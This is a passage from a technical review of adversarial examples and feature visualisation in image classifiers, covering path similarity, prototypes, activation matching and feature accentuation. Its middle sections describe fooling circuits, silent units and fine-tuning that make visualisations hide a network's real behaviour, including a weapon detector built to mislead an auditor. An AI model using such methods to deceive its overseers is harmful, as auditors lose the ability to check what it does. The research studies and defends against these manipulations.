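Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₜ and wₛ are the weights the network uses to compute the two logits. Gradient-based attacks found perturbations in almost this direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

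The experiment also suggests a different reason for transfer, which is that networks arrange their features in similar ways. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. With a correlation pattern across all classes, every network arranged its features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. On this view, the data still matter because they determine which features overlap.

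Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between classes in the last layer to predict how an attack would change the logits of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the logit for "ship". The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual effects on CIFAR-10.

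| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The trend was similar without a narrow layer. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and they present it as an addition to earlier explanations. A feature's robustness could therefore depend on whether the network stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision. Their results support this modest claim. With ten dimensions for ten classes, attacks still succeeded, but overlaps in the last layer predicted little of their effect on other classes. Interference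 in earlier layers may contribute, but measuring it would first require finding the features in those layers.

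## Do optimised images pass through the network as photographs do?

Feature visualisations can help to explain a network's layers only if the network processes them much as it processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier. In about the first two thirds of its layers, the network processed a visualisation of a class almost as differently from photographs of that class as it processed photographs of other classes.

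### The path-similarity test

Path similarity measures how closely two inputs' activations correlate in each layer. Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the activations have the same rank order for both inputs and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because a network's activations for any two images have something in common. At every layer, the researchers therefore rescaled it with two reference values from photographs:

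normalised similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here v is the average correlation between visualisations of a class and photographs of that class, s is the average between photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means visualisations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if s is 0.50, d is 0.40 and v is 0.42, the score is 0.2.

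They visualised units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each with the standard method of Olah and colleagues, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. They still had to sample, because comparing photographs across all 1,000 classes and all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years at three comparisons per second.

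The normalised similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary linear correlation gave the same pattern. Some rise near the end is expected because the optimisation directly raises a score in the last layer. Comparing only the late layers would miss the earlier differences. Because of memory limits, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), for example, uses only a network's final features to measure how far generated tissue images are from real ones.

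Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. Their objection concerns the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to object parts and complex concepts. If the activations a "cat" visualisation produces in those layers are no closer to a cat photograph's than a pizza picture's are, the visualisation can't explain how the network recognises cats.

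The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that any unusual image would fail as visualisations do, by taking new reference values from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Either unfamiliarity is not the cause, or visualisations are far more unfamiliar than NINCO's photographs.

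The correlation also depends on where features appear in an image, which counts against visualisations. Inception-V1's largest layer has 802,816 activations, one for each of 64 filters at each of 112 by 112 positions, and the correlation compares them position by position. Visualisations often repeat a motif across the whole picture. An image covered in cat ears could activate the same filters as a photograph of a cat and still correlate weakly with it, because the ears are in different places. Photographs of cats also differ in where the ears are, but each photograph usually shows only two. A low score therefore shows that the activations differ, but not necessarily that the features do.

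### A circuit that separates photographs from visualisations

In an ordinary network, optimised images and photographs produce different activations. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a network can be modified so that its visualisations are completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They added a fooling circuit, a small group of units that gives one output for photographs and another for visualisations.

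Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. A separate small classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation in progress. Three more units combine these values:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. With k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8, a photograph gives E = 1, so B is max(0, 3 − 100) = 0, C is 8 and A is 8, the activation of the feather unit. A visualisation gives E = 0, so B is 3, C is max(0, 8 − 100) = 0 and A is 3, the activation of the donut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a donut, even though A responds to feathers whenever the input is a photograph.

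The classifier's task is easy because a visualisation that starts from noise doesn't look like a photograph at any stage. The researchers trained E on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of visualisation, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. Turning off all the random transformations in the visualisation method did not reduce E's accuracy.

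They then added the circuit to every unit in Inception-V1's last layer, so that each class produced another class's visualisation. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, because E occasionally misclassifies a photograph as a visualisation. In another version, they stored the Mona Lisa directly in the weights of an added filter, and it appeared in the visualisation.

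Their other method needs no classifier. It relies on visualisations usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. For example, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimised for TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain responses. The image raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. Geirhos and colleagues added "silent units" whose output stays at zero for all photographs and becomes positive only at higher activations. Beyond that point, the silent unit dominates the gradient and determines the picture. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked when the visualisation started from a photograph.

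Robust networks, which produce more recognisable visualisations, can be manipulated in the same way. E was still 99.19% accurate on visualisations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, without being retrained. The silent units needed a lower threshold, because some photographs activate a unit in the robust network more strongly than its visualisation does. The lower threshold reduced the network's accuracy slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%. Adversarial training thus reduces the difference between the activations of photographs and visualisations but does not eliminate it.

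### Redirecting a visualisation by retraining the network

Anyone who inspects a network's architecture could notice an added circuit. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, left the architecture unchanged and fine-tuned the existing weights. A search that starts from noise passes through a region of images far from any photograph. The fine-tuning reshapes a feature's activation in that region, so that at every image q the gradient points towards a chosen target image t:

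gradient at q = γ(t − q)

Each step of gradient ascent with step size ε multiplies the remaining distance to the target by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, about 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. Bareeva and colleagues proved this for plain gradient ascent. In their experiments, the manipulation also worked with random transformations, though less exactly. Another term in the training loss penalises any change to the layer's activations on real photographs.

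The researchers steered ResNet-50's visualisation of "wolf spider" towards a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The new visualisation showed the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, though not the whole composition. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other photographs almost perfectly. Larger networks could be manipulated with less loss of accuracy. Among 16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the smallest lost 51 percentage points and the largest about 2.

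In a case study, Bareeva and colleagues showed how someone could use this to mislead an auditor. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP and deliberately labelled assault rifles as harmless. An auditor who visualised the features behind the "non-weapon" predictions would normally see a rifle and discover the problem. After the manipulation, the visualisation showed a penguin, while the detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and 98% of other weapons correctly.

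A simple defence is to look at the photographs that activate a feature most. About 91 of the 100 photographs that most activated the rifle feature were the same before and after the manipulation, and none in either set showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, but a photograph of a Dalmatian now activated the unit most. This defence can also fail. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed a unit's optimised images and its most activating photographs at the same time in AlexNet and ResNet-50. Visual circuits, which are groups of connected units that researchers interpret together, somewhat resisted that attack, but a modified attack changed them too.

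These manipulations matter less for adversarial examples that stay close to a photograph. Silent units become active only when activations exceed those that photographs produce, and the fine-tuning preserves the network's behaviour on photographs. A search that makes a small change and stops at the decision boundary may therefore never reach the altered region, though none of these studies tested this. The same reasoning does not apply to an optimisation that continues far past the boundary.

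### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Manipulation requires access to the network. Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on feature visualisation that applies to unmanipulated networks, even when the visualisation method always finds the true maximum.

Let f be the activation of a unit, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose someone knows the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with the activations themselves, and wants to predict f for another image x. One safe rule is to guess the midpoint every time, since the error can then be at most half the range:

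|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem states that no rule for guessing has a better guarantee. For any rule and any function f that a neural network can compute, a network can also compute another function that has the same maximum and minimum at the same images, but for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some image.

The proof needs only simple functions. Take "images" that consist of a single number between 0 and 1, and suppose f has its minimum of 0 at 0.2 and its maximum of 1 at 0.8. At least two functions fit these known images. One is 0 up to 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.8 and stays there. The other is 0 up to 0.2, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.5 and stays there. Their values at 0.5 are 0 and 1, so any guess at f(0.5) is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. It is also impossible to tell whether f(0.5) is closer to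 the maximum or the minimum.

Both functions only rise, so knowing that f is monotonic would not help. Knowing that f is convex (curved upwards everywhere) could at best halve the guaranteed error. Constant functions and straight lines with one input variable can be predicted exactly, but an image has thousands of variables.

The same problem arises when someone tries to infer a decision boundary from a class's ideal image. Suppose a line of images runs from a network's ideal dog to its ideal cat. The "dog" logit falls steadily from 10 to 0 along this line, while the "cat" logit starts at 0 and ends at 10. Even with both ideal images and their scores fixed, the boundary could be almost anywhere between them, depending on how the "cat" logit changes in between.

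| "Cat" logit between the two images | Position of the tie |
|---|---|
| rises to 10 by position 0.2, then stays level | 0.17 |
| rises steadily | 0.50 |
| stays at 0 until position 0.8, then rises to 10 | 0.83 |

Maximising the margin instead of a logit wouldn't help, because the image with the largest margin does not reveal where the margin reaches zero.

A network may even assign an image optimised to raise one class's logit to a different class. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) had several ImageNet networks classify their own visualisations. With the Fourier parameterisation, ResNet-50 assigned only 21% of its visualisations to the target class, DenseNet121 16% and ConvNeXt 60%.

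This limit applies differently to an adversarial search, which computes the margin at every image it visits and can stop at the boundary. Inferring where the boundary lies elsewhere still requires an assumption about how fast the margin can change. If the margin between two classes changes by at most L per unit of distance, the network cannot reverse its ranking of those classes within a distance m/L of an image with margin m. Geirhos and colleagues likewise found that a known limit on the rate of change can allow predictions from visualisations, but only if the limit is low enough.

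The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a misleading alternative exists, but not that training would produce one, and the researchers leave open how often that happens. In earlier experiments they discuss, people used a unit's visualisations to choose which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, but better still when shown strongly activating photographs instead. The task was also easier than the one in the theorem, because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

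Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret, as their theory predicts. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they measured how much the gradient changed direction in the first steps of an ascent from a photograph. People interpreted a unit more successfully when the direction changed less, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A measure of the whole path's straightness did not predict success, so this evidence is preliminary.

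### Prototype generation

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) responded to a 2023 preprint of this work. They accepted that visualisations come with no guarantee, but pointed out that test sets don't either, since two networks can produce the same outputs on every test image and differ on the next one. They also argued that low path similarity is a defect of the usual optimisation method and that a different method can correct it.

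Tagade and Rumbelow start from random pixel values and change them until all 1,000 ImageNet classes have about the same probability. The result is an extreme case of an ambiguous prediction, on an image that shows nothing. They then raise the logit of one class under a smoothness penalty. Before each step, they apply a random transformation that can rescale the image by up to 30%, rotate it by up to 180 degrees and shift it by up to half its width. They change the pixels directly because they found that the Fourier parameterisation made the images less representative of their class. They call the finished image a prototype.

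To evaluate the prototypes, they averaged the network's activations for 100 photographs of each class and correlated other images' activations with the class average. The table gives the mean correlation across all layers for 11 randomly chosen classes.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
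| Photograph of a different class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes scored slightly higher than real photographs of the same class. Tagade and Rumbelow also report ResNet-18 scores for the standard method on three of the classes. The standard method scored 0.33 for a mosquito net, 0.22 for an Alaskan malamute and 0.31 for a flute, while the prototypes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. The standard visualisations were less similar to the class average than photographs of other classes typically are. This supports the original criticism of the standard method and suggests that the choice of optimisation makes a large difference.

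The table also helps to interpret the normalised scores in the original test. Photographs of the same class are on average only about 0.1 more similar than photographs of different classes, and the curves separate clearly only near the end of the network. The normalised score divides by this small difference, so a low score in an early layer is weak evidence against a visualisation. In those layers, two photographs of cats are hardly more alike than a cat and an aeroplane. The middle and later layers are more informative.

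Prototypes outscore photographs when both are compared with a class average, but this does not show that prototypes are more natural. Suppose a photograph's activations consist of a part shared by the whole class and an equally variable part specific to that photograph. Two photographs from the class would then correlate at 0.5, and one photograph would correlate with the average of many at about 0.71. An image containing only the shared part would correlate with the average almost perfectly, though no photograph looks like that. Geirhos and colleagues compared visualisations with individual photographs, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

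Tagade and Rumbelow also used path similarity to choose their transformations. They tried 125 combinations on the goldfish class in ResNet-18 and kept the one with the highest score, so a high score on ResNet-18 is less surprising. However, goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, and the prototypes did just as well on Inception-V1, so the improvement is not confined to the case used for tuning. They acknowledge that the method does not protect against fooling circuits.

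### Two predictions drawn from prototypes

A more demanding test is whether a prototype helps someone predict what the network will do with new photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow examined ResNet-18's prototypes for two related classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard" (the square cap worn at graduations). The gown prototype prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the mortarboard prototype showed a face only faintly. From this they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people and would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face was visible.

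They then collected photographs from the internet to test both predictions.

| Photographs | Correct | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|
| Gowns on lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Gowns on darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the first is within sampling error. With the 50 photographs per group that Tagade and Rumbelow describe, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points. The observed difference of 12.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 31 points, which includes zero. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take around 220 photographs per group. The figures are also inconsistent, because 72.5% of 50 is not a whole number. Getting 29 correct out of 40 would give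 72.5%, but a smaller group would make the result even less certain.

The difference for mortarboards is larger, at 21.8 points, but Tagade and Rumbelow do not give the group sizes. With 50 photographs per group, it would be about three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance, but with 20 it would be within sampling error.

This second prediction is more relevant to decision boundaries because it came from comparing the prototypes of two neighbouring classes and concerned a feature that moves photographs towards the boundary between them. The researchers used mortarboard photographs with no visible gowns, and the average probability of "academic gown" was 0.05 without a face and 0.25 with one. But photographs with faces may differ in other ways, such as having a smaller or partly hidden cap. Adding a face to the same photograph would show whether the face itself raises the probability.

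Such a prediction can succeed without contradicting the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee of success. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration rather than for confirming hypotheses. On that advice, the prototypes were useful for suggesting what to test, but the evidence has to come from the photographs.

### Matching activations instead of maximising them

Newer methods try to keep optimised images close to photographs by changing the objective. Görgün and colleagues take 50 photographs of a class and record the distribution of each channel's activations in several layers. They then optimise an image until its activations have nearly the same distributions. For each channel, the method sorts the activations of the photographs and of the new image by size, and reduces the squared differences between values of the same rank. An image covered in ears would produce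 too many high activations in a channel that responds to ears, so the method discourages repetition that isn't in the photographs.

ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting images to the intended class. CLIP, which was not used to optimise them, recognised 67%, compared with 69% of real photographs and 7% of images made with the Fourier parameterisation. In a study, 58 participants also rated the new images as clearer and described them more accurately.

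These results make higher path similarity plausible, but none of them measures it. Sorting discards the positions of the activations, while path similarity compares activations position by position, so two images can have identical distributions in every channel and still correlate weakly. A score that first averaged each channel over all positions would be a fairer test of this method, and of visualisations in general.

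A high score would not be conclusive either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass in a data set where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow in a field would pass the path-similarity test but hide that the unit does not respond to cows. Matching photographs' activations increases this risk because it can add features that the network does not rely on. Görgün and colleagues reduce the risk by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the weighted image kept mainly the cap and lost the stem. It was probably more faithful to the network but harder for people to recognise.

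Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a range of samples. They start from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and give more weight to images that activate a feature s:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

When β is zero, the samples are ordinary images. Raising β favours images with stronger activation, but unnatural images remain unlikely because their p(x) is small. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to p, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model and apply the method to features of DINOv3, a recent vision network.

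Sampling at several values of β would show how images change as activation increases, which a single maximum cannot show. But, as with other searches that use a generative network, some of the images' content may come from the diffusion model instead of the network under study. A search that starts from a photograph does not depend on a generative network, and its activations are natural at least at the start.

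## Feature accentuation: starting from a photograph and strengthening a rival class

An optimisation that starts from a photograph begins with natural activations, but they may not stay natural. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways earlier attempts with ordinary networks went wrong. When researchers did not limit the change, hallucinated objects spread across the whole picture, as in the DeepDream images of 2015. When they kept the result close to the photograph, the activation rose but the picture looked the same, as in a classic adversarial attack. Feature accentuation aims to change the photograph visibly, but mostly where it already contains something the target responds to.

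With a rival class as the target, the method produces counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change for the network to choose another class. The earlier paper *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) calls robustness "a necessary requirement" for counterfactual images made directly in image space, because an ordinary network changes its prediction before the image visibly changes. Other researchers add a generative network. For example, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) combine an adversarial attack with a diffusion model in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*. Hamblin and colleagues used neither a robust network nor a generative one.

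### The objective and its settings

Feature accentuation solves this problem:

maximise over z: average over τ of [ f(τ(x)) − λ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖ ], with x = F⁻¹(z)

x₀ is the seed photograph and x is the changed image. The function f gives the activation of the target, such as a class logit or a single unit, and a gives all the activations in one intermediate layer. The first term rewards a stronger target, and the second penalises any change in the intermediate layer. λ sets the strength of the penalty. τ is a random crop with a little added noise. F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds the image from a set of waves, z.

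The search starts from the Fourier waves that reproduce the photograph. On Inception-V1, Hamblin and colleagues found that changing the pixels directly mostly added adversarial noise, while the Fourier parameterisation produced changes that people could recognise. They also tried MACO, fixing the strength of each wave to its value in the photograph. The results were slightly noisier and had less contrast, probably because the constraint was too tight.

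At each of 100 steps, the program takes 16 random crops, between 5% and 99% of the picture's width and height, and averages the objective over them. It crops the seed and the changed image in the same places, because otherwise the penalty might compare the iguana's head with its tail, and would be large even for an unchanged photograph. Small crops effectively zoom in and sharpen details. But when Hamblin and colleagues used only small crops, tiny hallucinated objects appeared all over the picture, so they mixed all sizes.

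The step size also has to suit a photograph. A step size that works well when starting from noise can move the image so far from the photograph in the first few steps that the penalty never brings it back.

### Small changes and visible changes

*Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that finding a counterfactual image and finding an adversarial example are formally the same problem, since both involve finding the nearest image that the network assigns to a different class. The result therefore depends on how distance is measured. Unlike most attacks, feature accentuation measures it inside the network.

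Hamblin and colleagues explain the effect of this choice with striped images. Suppose one grey image has a brightness of 100 everywhere, another has 102 everywhere, and a third has alternating stripes of 100 and 102. With n pixels, the two plain images are 2√n apart in L2 distance, but the striped image is only 1.41√n from each of them, so it lies between them in pixel space. Yet people notice the stripes even when they cannot tell the plain images apart. Edge detectors in the early layers of a network respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, so they give the same response to both plain images and a different one to the stripes.

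Penalising pixel distance does little to discourage faint patterns. When Hamblin and colleagues used this penalty, such patterns appeared across the whole image, including the background. Penalising distance in an early layer's activations discourages these patterns more strongly, and when the team used that penalty instead, the changes were concentrated on the relevant objects.

The cost is that the change is no longer the smallest one. Suppose a margin of 3 can close in two ways, through a faint pattern or through a change to an object's shape:

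| | Faint pattern | Change of shape |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in margin per unit of pixel distance | 3 | 0.5 |
| Early-layer distance per unit of pixel distance | 20 | 2 |
| Pixel distance to the boundary | 1 | 6 |
| Early-layer distance to the boundary | 20 | 12 |

A pixel penalty favours the pattern, which reaches the decision boundary with a sixth of the pixel change that the change of shape needs. An early-layer penalty favours the change of shape, which people are more likely to see and understand. Both images lie on the same boundary, but only the patterned image is a good guide to how close the photograph is to it.

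With the same numbers, λ determines which changes are worthwhile. For each unit of pixel distance, the pattern gains 3 and incurs a penalty of 20λ, while the change of shape gains 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 2λ. At λ = 0.1 both are worthwhile, and the pattern gives the larger net gain. At λ = 0.2 only the change of shape is worthwhile. At λ = 0.3 neither is, and the photograph stays as it was. This cut-off exists because the penalty is proportional to the distance instead of its square, so even the first tiny change is penalised at the full rate.

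Hamblin and colleagues found a "sensitive region" of λ. Below it, the images looked like those made without a penalty, and above it they looked like the seed. They measured this region for 50 random photographs in Inception-V1 and VGG11. It differed clearly between the two networks but little between photographs, so a researcher can choose λ once for each network. To compare layers and parameterisations, they made images at six values of λ from 0.05 to 10 and kept the most natural-looking one, so the comparisons show each setting at its best, as judged by eye.

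The penalty must not be applied to too deep a layer either, because it would then allow large distortions. Very different images can have similar deep activations, as Ilyas and colleagues found when they matched images' activations in a standard network. Hamblin and colleagues mostly used the mixed3a layer of Inception-V1. For AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, they used the layer closest to a quarter of the way through the network and showed a few successful examples from each.

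The visible changes in feature accentuation probably depend on the Fourier parameterisation, the crops and the length of the search, as well as on the activation-based distance. The distance alone is not enough to make a change visible. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses an activation-based distance called LPIPS, which compares two images' activations at several layers, to define attacks that change a prediction while the image still looks similar to people.

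Other methods produce visible changes without this penalty. Fort and Whitaker also applied their sum of layers at different resolutions to a photograph of a road. They used text descriptions as targets for CLIP to add snow or a distant volcano while keeping the layout of the scene.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, changed the direction of each step instead. Many networks contain units that pass on positive values and block negative ones. Backpropagation sends no gradient through blocked units, even those that a slightly different image would activate. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced this on-off rule with a gradual one, but only in the backward calculation, so the network's predictions and decision boundary stayed the same.

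On ResNet-50, ten steps in the new direction produced sharp features of the target class, such as an ostrich's neck, eyes and beak in photographs without an ostrich, while ten steps along the ordinary gradient produced mostly noise. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the new direction also gave better predictions of how the network's output responds to changes in the image, reducing a standard measure of error by a factor of 5.5 for ResNet-50, 3.3 for VGG11 and 2.8 for a vision transformer.

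However, the changes were less specific to the target class. On ResNet-50, the similarity between the changes for one class and those for a random other class was 0.212, against 0.002 for the ordinary gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the method reuses features that several classes share. That may be harmless in an explanation, but strengthening a feature shared by the predicted class and its rival does little to reduce the margin between them. Their main results do not include how often the new images changed the network's prediction.

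### The iguana and the misclassified photographs

Hamblin and colleagues introduce feature accentuation with a photograph of an iguana that excites several class logits in Inception-V1. Attribution maps, heat maps of the regions that influence an output, show which parts of the photograph support each class, but not what the network recognises there. A feature visualisation of "terrapin" (a kind of turtle) shows what the class responds to in general, but is hard to relate to this iguana. Accentuating the "terrapin" logit makes the iguana look more like a terrapin. Repeating this for the other classes gives variants of the same photograph, which a viewer can compare to see which parts of the animal each class could be responding to.

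The researchers also used the method on misclassified photographs, strengthening the class the network had wrongly predicted. Inception-V1 had labelled a barber shop as a truck, and in the accentuated image the shop's wrinkled curtain became the side of a truck. In an archery photograph labelled as a chainsaw, the network seemed to have treated the arrows' orange tips as the handle and their grey shafts as the blade.

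These explanations are plausible, but they are interpretations of pictures. Recolouring the arrow tips and classifying the photograph again would test whether the orange matters. The accentuations also move the image away from the decision boundary, because they strengthen the class that already has the highest logit. To find out what would correct the mistake, a researcher would have to accentuate the true class, which is "barber shop" in the first example.

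A visible change does not prove that the photograph contained any trace of the target. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrate this with the classes that the iguana photograph inhibits most, one of which is "school bus". Gradient ascent can raise any logit, however low it starts, so accentuation still puts features of a school bus into the picture. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the target perfectly is at a local maximum and hardly changes, so the amount of change does not measure the evidence in the photograph.

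To deal with this, Hamblin and colleagues combine the accentuation with an attribution map that works as a mask. Where the map is high, the viewer sees the changed image, and where it is low, the original photograph. Heat maps usually have their scale set by the highest value in the same image, which can make a negligible trace of a feature look strong. The researchers instead set the scale from a large collection of photographs:

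opacity = 0 if u ≤ u₁; (u − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) if u₁ < u < u₂; 1 if u ≥ u₂

Here u is the attribution at one place in the image, and u₁ and u₂ are two percentiles of all attributions in the collection. If u₁ is 0.2 and u₂ is 1.0, a region with an attribution of 0.6 shows the accentuation at half strength. If no region of an iguana photograph has an attribution above 0.2 for "school bus", the mask hides the whole accentuation.

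The mask is only as reliable as the attribution method behind it, and Hamblin and colleagues leave that choice open. Masking also produces a new image, which may not change the network's prediction even if the full accentuation does, so anyone who wants to use it as an adversarial example has to classify it again.

The researchers also replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, a few layers at a time, and accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards four bird classes. With the trained network, the picture changed towards the chosen bird. As more layers became random, the changes began to look unrelated to the target and then stopped, because the penalty dominated. The images therefore depend on what the network has learned. Some attribution methods fail to show this dependence in the same test.

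### How the network and people respond to the images

Hamblin and colleagues checked whether a network processes accentuations as it processes photographs by measuring path similarity in Inception-V1 for 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes. They accentuated each photograph towards its own class, then correlated the accentuated image's activations with those of the other photographs in that class. They excluded the original photograph because including it would have raised the score trivially.

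On average, the accentuations were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. Hamblin and colleagues call them "super-natural". Without the penalty, their activations moved towards those of ordinary feature visualisations. With a very strong penalty, the scores were excellent in early layers but fell in later ones, so an intermediate λ worked best.

This is much better than the result Geirhos and colleagues got for visualisations that start from noise. Part of the improvement follows from the method, because the starting point and the penalty both keep the early activations close to those of a real photograph. As with Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes, an image that scores higher than photographs is not necessarily more natural.

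A more important limit for adversarial images is that the experiment accentuated every photograph towards its own class. It therefore cannot show whether a photograph of a dog accentuated towards "cat" would follow the path of a cat, keep the path of a dog or do neither.

Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict a unit's behaviour. They chose 50 random units in a later layer of Inception-V1. For each unit, participants saw two crops of photographs and had to choose the one that activates the unit more strongly. One group first saw an accentuated image, another saw the photograph that activates the unit most, and a third got no explanation.

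| Explanation | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Most activating photograph | 55.9% |
| Accentuation | 58.4% |

The standard errors are all near 5 percentage points, so even the 8.1-point difference between accentuations and no explanation could easily be due to chance. Yet Hamblin and colleagues report p = 0.021, without saying in the text or appendix which comparison it belongs to. They also report a total of 298 participants, but the three groups had 98, 97 and 98 people, which adds up to 293.

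The standard errors equal those of a test in which each person answered one question. But the researchers excluded people with unusually high or low accuracy, which makes sense only if each person answered many. If everyone answered all 50, the standard errors would be about 0.7 points. The p-value for the 2.5-point difference between accentuations and photographs would then be about 0.01, and the p-values for comparisons with the no-explanation condition would be far smaller. The reported p = 0.021 is therefore probably for the comparison between accentuations and photographs. But the result comes from 50 units with one question each, and a 2.5-point gap might disappear with another 50.

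The design also favoured accentuations. The researchers made each unit's accentuation from an image that activated the unit strongly but was as different as possible from the photograph shown to the other group. They then chose both answer options for their similarity to this starting image, so the options were closely related to the accentuation but not to the photograph. This design suits explaining a particular image, but it doesn't show that accentuations are better explanations in general.

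### Turning accentuations into an adversarial data set

Hamblin and colleagues did not build an adversarial data set or test whether their method could produce one. In their closest experiment, they measured the useful range of λ by accentuating the 50 photographs towards the class with the second-highest logit. They recorded how far the activations moved, but not whether the prediction changed. The following procedure extends their method.

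1. Classify a collection of labelled photographs. Keep those that the network gets right with a small margin between the predicted class p and the runner-up r. Add a comparison group with larger margins.
2. Starting from each seed, maximise the rival's logit minus the predicted class's logit, with the penalty on an early layer.
3. After every step, classify the whole image without crops or noise. Stop when r has the highest logit, and keep the last two images, one from each side of the boundary.
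4. Repeatedly halve the line between those two images to find the tie.
5. Record the distances, the network's predictions and the labels that people give.

The objective in the second step is

average over τ of [ zᵣ(τ(x)) − zₚ(τ(x)) − λ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖ ]

Hamblin and colleagues maximise one logit alone, which may also raise the logit of a similar class, as with hartebeest and impala. Maximising the difference between the two logits removes the reward for features that the classes share.

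The third step checks the whole picture separately because the rival class can be ahead on average over the crops while the whole picture still has its old label, and a data set needs the label of the whole picture. Rounding the pixel values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file before each check ensures that saving the picture does not undo the change of label.

A seed with a small margin may change class before the image visibly changes. In the earlier example, with a margin of 0.3, a change of a twentieth of one brightness level was enough. An accentuation that needed six times as much would still change each value by only about a third of a level. Stopping when the class flips would then produce the invisible changes that feature accentuation was designed to avoid.

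One solution is to keep two images for each seed. The first lies on the boundary and is used for measurement. The second is for people to inspect, and is made by continuing the search until the rival's logit leads by a fixed amount, such as 6. It shows what strengthens the rival class, which may differ from what changed the prediction at the boundary.

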